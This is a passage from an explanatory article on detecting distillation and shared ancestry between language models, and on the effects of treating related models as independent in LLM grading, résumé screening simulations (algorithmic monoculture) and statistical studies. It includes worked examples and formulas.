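| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

Lee and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of more distillation. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 score almost as high as OpenAI's own May version of GPT-4o. But the ranking depends on the measure. When measured by two-word overlap, Microsoft's Phi-4 is closer to the August GPT-4o than the May version is, and DeepSeek-V3 drops below Mistral Large 2.

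To check that the rating responds to distillation, a small Qwen model was fine-tuned on the evaluation data. Its score on the reasoning prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Training on a teacher's replies therefore seems to raise the score, at least for prompts the student has already seen. This doesn't show that a high-scoring model must have learned from GPT-4o.

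Shared training data can also raise the score. One of the three prompt sets came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. A developer who trains on such a collection learns from OpenAI's models without sending them a prompt. Similar post-training could raise the score as well.

**A common teacher** is even harder to rule out. In the earlier example of two students who each repeat 80% of their teacher's errors, the second student repeats 80% of the errors that the first picked up, the same rate as if it had learned from the first directly. A tester who doesn't know about the teacher could easily conclude that one student copied the other, and could name either one as the copier. The similarity between Kimi's and Claude's use of tools likewise doesn't show whether one learned from the other or both learned from a common teacher.

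Errors that the first student makes and the teacher doesn't are more informative. If the second student repeats them and unrelated models don't, it probably learned from the first student. That comparison requires access to the teacher, or at least a good guess about which model it was. The controls should include other models that learned from the same public data, because otherwise similarity that comes from the data can look like evidence that one model learned from another.

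The teacher's owner can watermark the teacher's text in advance by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that students can learn to reproduce a watermark but lose it with further fine-tuning. Finding the watermark in a student's output is therefore good evidence that the student trained on the teacher's text, wherever it got that text, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the student didn't.

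### What a positive result proves

| Finding | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units line up | The models share inherited weights | Which came first |
| More matching tokens than any control | Descent is likely if the controls had similar training | Whether common data or a common teacher explains the match |
| Probabilities follow the training order | The model depends on that particular training run | Whether the link runs through weights or outputs |
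| A candidate enters the provenance set | It is unusually close to the model under test | Whether it is an ancestor |
| Lower cosine with a witness | It is the likelier parent of two known relatives | Whether there were models in between |
| High rated similarity of replies | The models write alike | Why they do |

The training-order test does not distinguish a model that inherited the parent's weights from one trained on the parent's outputs, because neither is independent of the parent's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that had inherited weights, so it is unclear whether the trace of training order survives distillation.

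None of these results measures how often two models make the same mistakes. A tiny p-value makes it nearly certain that two models are related, but it doesn't show how closely. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-word probabilities were closer to those of the original Llama, which started from separate random weights, than to those of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2. A customer who avoided CodeLlama because of its ancestry might therefore have chosen a model that behaved more like Llama 2, such as the original Llama.

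Strong agreement between two models does not prove common ancestry. For example, the 99.87% match between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 remains unexplained. A licensing dispute calls for a test of descent, preferably one that uses the models' weights. Someone who wants a second opinion from another model should measure how strongly the two models' errors correlate on the kind of question they plan to ask, even when the ancestry is known.

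## What goes wrong when related models are treated as independent?

Mistaking related models for independent ones matters most when one model grades another, when several firms use the models to screen the same people, and when a researcher counts each model as a separate data point. Unrelated models also share many errors, so replacing a related model with an unrelated one removes only part of the problem.

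### Models that grade their relatives

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model grades another, using its own answers as the answer key. On HELM, they used the most accurate model from a company as the judge and compared the accuracy it gave to other models with their true accuracy.

Such a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong. Its score for a model is therefore off by

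$$\Pr[\text{both wrong, same answer}] - \Pr[\text{model right, judge wrong}].$$

The score is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. If B from the earlier worked example judges A, A scores 85.2%, although it is right on only 80% of questions. An equally accurate model with independent errors would score 65.3%.

A weak model is rarely right where a strong judge is wrong, so it seldom loses marks for correct answers, and its score tends to be too high. A model stronger than the judge loses marks for correct answers when the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects for every judge, and the inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

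Errors that a model shares with its judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades answers to 1,000 questions by comparing them with its own, 200 of which are wrong. A related model answers 600 questions correctly, including 20 of those 200, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on another 150. An unrelated model answers 700 correctly, including 80 of the 200, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 60. The judge scores the related model at 73% and the unrelated model at 68%, even though the unrelated model is more accurate.

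Goel and colleagues found a real case like this. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers, and nine judges marked the free-text answers from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, nevertheless marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

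Across judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge (measured by CAPA) averaged 0.84. Some correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble strong judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. They call judges' preference for similar models affinity bias. Part of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality, since multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect guide to free-text accuracy. Even so, excluding the judge from its own ranking doesn't remove the bias, because related models are still ranked.

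Adding judges doesn't cancel a bias they share. On the sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the right label for only 16.5% of pairs. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, which takes a lot of human labelling. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that statistical correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

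Relatedness also limits how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained strong students on the answers of weaker supervisors, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The students improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Systemic exclusion occurs when every available decision-maker rejects the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated it by having 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm used the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest.

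If $n$ firms each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, a share of $0.75^n$ would get no interview, which is about 0.3% for 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview even with 20 firms. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get no interview, because the firms would all interview the same people. Restricting the firms to one company's models, or to the newest model from each company, excluded somewhat more people than choosing from all the models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of using a single model.

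Some of the excluded résumés were probably poor fits for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure how many people the firms treated wrongly. Twenty perfect evaluators who each accepted the best quarter would all reject the same 75%. Human ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs give more direct evidence of shared error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because both gaps are measured from the same human rating and share any mistake in it. The correlation was 0.021 higher for models from the same company, with a standard error of 0.012, so the data show no clear effect of relatedness here.

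Being shut out of interviews also differs from being shut out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under any ranking system. Suppose three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless whether the firms share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or rank separately (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

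This argument applies only when the number of places is fixed. If ten lenders each approve anyone whose score passes a set threshold, ten independent scores give a borrower more chances than one shared score. Some of the extra loans will be mistakes, but a creditworthy borrower with an unusual record is much less likely to be rejected by all ten lenders.

### Worse hires and better matches

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions, using a model in which two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate in its own ranking. A firm can get its ranking from a private evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, however accurate the private evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm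 that each firm prefers to use regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used that algorithm.

In an invented example of this, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A private evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%. (Both follow the Mallows model, in which each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

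| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.236 each instead of 1.241. The second firm to hire now uses the same list as the first, including any errors in it, whereas a fresh evaluation might have caught a good candidate the first firm missed.

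The loss is tiny, and it occurs only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, while above it both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when each firm chooses a source of advice in its own interest, the firms' hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible set of choices. This holds for any number of firms and sources. The proof looks at the people the firms would hire under the best set of choices. If, under self-interested choices, the firms that choose earlier hire people who account for at least half of that value, the market keeps that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn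 comes, and firms could capture it by switching sources. Since they prefer not to switch, they must already be getting at least as much. The proof requires every source to be more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the advice is systematically biased, the loss can be much larger.

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) reached a more favourable result for applicants. In their model, many firms fill a fixed number of jobs, and each firm estimates an applicant's true value with some random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error, so anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. Applicants therefore end up at firms they like more, on average.

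Firms make worse hires when their models share errors than when the errors are independent. With independent errors, an applicant needs only one estimate above the bar all firms share, and with many firms, nearly every applicant's highest estimate is raised by luck. That luck mostly evens out across applicants, so the strongest ones get the jobs. This depends on large errors being rare, and Hedden and Raghavan note that when large errors are common, independent evaluation can come close to hiring at random.

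Both theories imply that monoculture can harm firms. Their conclusions about welfare differ mainly because Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the quality of the hires and assume that applicants accept any offer, whereas Peng and Garg also consider which firms applicants prefer. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture makes some strong applicants more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get no job.

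Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings mostly support this. In simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, applicants liked their jobs most when all firms used the same model. In that case, submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely if firms chose at random, so monoculture reduced the advantage of people who can apply widely. Sharing a single randomly chosen model also gave firms the worst hires of any arrangement that used models. But firms got the best hires by using the newest model from each AI developer, even though those models' ratings were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

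### Fine-tunes as separate data points

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often open models flatter their users, and tests 40 of them, ten fine-tuned from each of four bases. The scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.5 between models with the same base. The usual formula, which assumes independent scores, gives a standard error of $10/\sqrt{40} = 1.58$ and a 95% confidence interval of ±3.1 points. But the evidence from models with the same base is partly redundant. By the Kish formula, the variance of the average is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as large, so the true standard error is 3.7. The ±3.1 interval would contain the true average only about 60% of the time.

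Clustering corrects for this. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the ten scores for each base and treats the four averages as the data. More generally, with $n$ models, scores $y_i$ and bases $g$, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{g} \Bigl( \sum_{i \in g} (y_i - \bar y) \Bigr)^2 .$$

Adding the deviations within each base before squaring them lets shared errors accumulate instead of averaging out. With four bases, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval becomes about ±11.8 points, nearly four times as wide.

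Clustered standard errors are still too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8–12%. Those figures treat each model as its own cluster, so grouping the models by base leaves even fewer clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent models to describe the models they tested and not to generalise to others.

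Statistical guides for testing language models usually deal with a different kind of dependence. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and allowed for the fact that questions on one subject tend to be hard for the same models. That is enough for a claim about those six. A claim about models in general also needs a term for the base, for example

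$$y_{mq} = \mu + \beta x_m + b_{\text{base}(m)} + u_m + v_q + \varepsilon_{mq},$$

where $x_m$ is the property under study, and $b$, $u$ and $v$ are random effects for the base, the model and the question.

Some researchers limit the number of relatives instead. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used at most three models from each publication, and got consistent results when it allowed for correlation between models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reduced 148 models to the best one in each of 96 families, which lowered its estimate of the effective number of dimensions in their benchmark scores from 4.80 to 4.33. It identified families by the first part of the model's name, which would put Composer 2 and Kimi in different families.

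Linguists face the same problem with related languages. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) argues that sampling a few languages from each family discards most of the data and still doesn't make the sample independent. Phylogenetic methods keep every language and use the family tree to estimate how similar each pair should be. *Computational Typology* (2025) adds that a single term for each family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the branches within the family.

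Language models can also be closely or distantly related. In Yang and Chen's data, scores correlated at 0.44–0.65 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, at about 0.71 among merges and adapters, and at about 0.90 among checkpoints of one training run, though the checkpoints correlated at only 0.556 on another combination of scores. A family tree could represent many of these differences.

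Differences between base models can distort a comparison, and wider intervals don't correct for that. If most of the models trained by reinforcement learning descend from Qwen and most of the others from Llama, a difference between the groups may come from the bases rather than the training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of confounding as a central weakness of studies that rely on public models. Comparing models within each base removes the base's direct contribution. But the effect of training may differ between families, and König and colleagues warn that pooling the families gives an average that may fit none of them.

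Related models can also give false reassurance when researchers use them to label data. Suppose a model labels an outcome $Y$ with error $e$, and the researcher estimates how $Y$ changes with $X$. The estimated slope is then off by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X, e)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

If a second model shares the first one's errors, it gives the same wrong slope, and the finding looks robust. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found widespread disagreement even among leading models, so the choice of labelling model can change a study's result. Relabelling the data with a separately pretrained model is more likely to expose the bias than relabelling it with one from the same lineage.

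### What helps once products share a base

Prompts and temperature are easy to change, but changing them usually does little to make outputs more independent. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which new prompts and sampling settings failed to restore the variety missing from one model's code. Kohli likewise found that such changes hardly affected the effective number of judges.

Raising the temperature can make errors coincide less often, but it does so by adding random errors. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one. At a temperature of 1.5, it still picks the wrong answer 81% of the time. If the right answer had the 90% instead, the same change would raise the error rate from 10% to 19%.

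**Different post-training data** helps if it corrects the base's particular mistakes, which most fine-tuning does not. Separate training runs may also correct the same ones. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent reinforcement-learning runs from each of two small models, and looked at problems that the starting model rarely solved. When the researchers split the runs into two halves and averaged the gains on each problem, the halves correlated at 0.89 for one starting model and 0.92 for the other. In a single run, the part of the gain common to all runs explained 28% and 36% of the variation between problems. Two firms that each pay for such training could therefore still be left with much the same unsolved problems. (DeepSeek made one of the two starting models from the other, so they are not independent evidence either.)

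In a November 2026 paper, Cohen and colleagues study how to resist monoculture by training several accurate classifiers from one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. One way is to divide the data. If a classifier trained on one part fails a given person with probability $q$, then $k$ classifiers trained on separate parts all fail that person with probability $q^k$. The classifiers will be less accurate, however, unless there is $k$ times as much data.

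Another way is to train every classifier on all the data with a replicable method. With its random seed fixed, such a method gives the same prediction for a person from two different samples with probability at least $1-\rho$. This sounds like the opposite of variety. But if the sample hardly affects the prediction, most of the errors must depend on the seed, and each new seed offers another chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues proved that for $q$ below one half, all $k$ classifiers fail the person with probability at most

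$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

on at least a share $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$ of training samples. With $q = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and five classifiers, the bound is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. But the data needed grows at least roughly as $1/\rho^2$, so the researchers consider dividing the data more practical unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

Neither method can add information that isn't in the data. In the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to $\gamma$ takes an amount of data proportional to $\log(1/\gamma)$, so going from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data. These results are theorems about yes-or-no classifiers, not experiments with language models.

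A shared base adds a risk that new seeds and new fine-tuning data may not remove. Let $q_B$ be the chance that a product fine-tuned from base $B$ fails a given person. If fine-tuning runs are independent once the base is fixed, then

$$\mathbb{E}_B[q_B^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}_B[q_B])^k,$$

where the left side is the chance that $k$ products with one base all fail, and the right side is the chance for $k$ products with separate bases. Suppose one base in ten has a blind spot for some kind of applicant. Products with the blind spot fail that applicant 90% of the time, and the others 1% of the time. Five products with a shared base all fail with probability 5.9%. With five separate bases, the probability is about one in 100,000.

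Separately pretrained models address this risk directly, but the calculation assumes that their blind spots are independent. Models from different companies share far too many errors for that assumption to hold, and in Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings, switching to another company's model made little difference. Pretraining another large model is extremely expensive for a developer, but a second model may cost a customer little more than another subscription, though the customer also loses accuracy if that model is weaker. The second model is worth paying for if its errors differ from the first model's on the customer's own questions.

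### The case for sharing the best model

If a shared model is accurate enough compared with the alternatives, the gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of variety, as it does for the two firms above once the algorithm passes 60.5%. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that uniformity needn't waste independent information. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of these estimates, worse hires when each used its own, and the worst hires when they all used the same single estimate.

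That result supports pooling separately trained models more than it supports adopting many versions of one model. The average works because the firms' errors were independent. Averaging fine-tunes of Alder would leave Alder's errors in place. But pooling separate models means paying to build and run them, which may remove much of the saving that made a shared model attractive.

Hedden and Raghavan also think that a single system makes discrimination easier to find and correct, since every decision comes from one ranking. This advantage is weaker for a lineage, because if Alder's developer fixes an error and releases new weights, Birch and Cedar keep the old ones until their makers rebuild their products.

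They find the objection about too little exploration more persuasive than the one about exclusion. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown success rates, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone saw the same record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. When people were divided into groups with separate records, it was more likely that some group would keep trying the better option, and society identified it more often. People in the simulation shared information rather than model weights, but employers who use the same screening model face a similar problem. If they never interview the applicants it underrates, they won't collect the evidence that would show the model is wrong.
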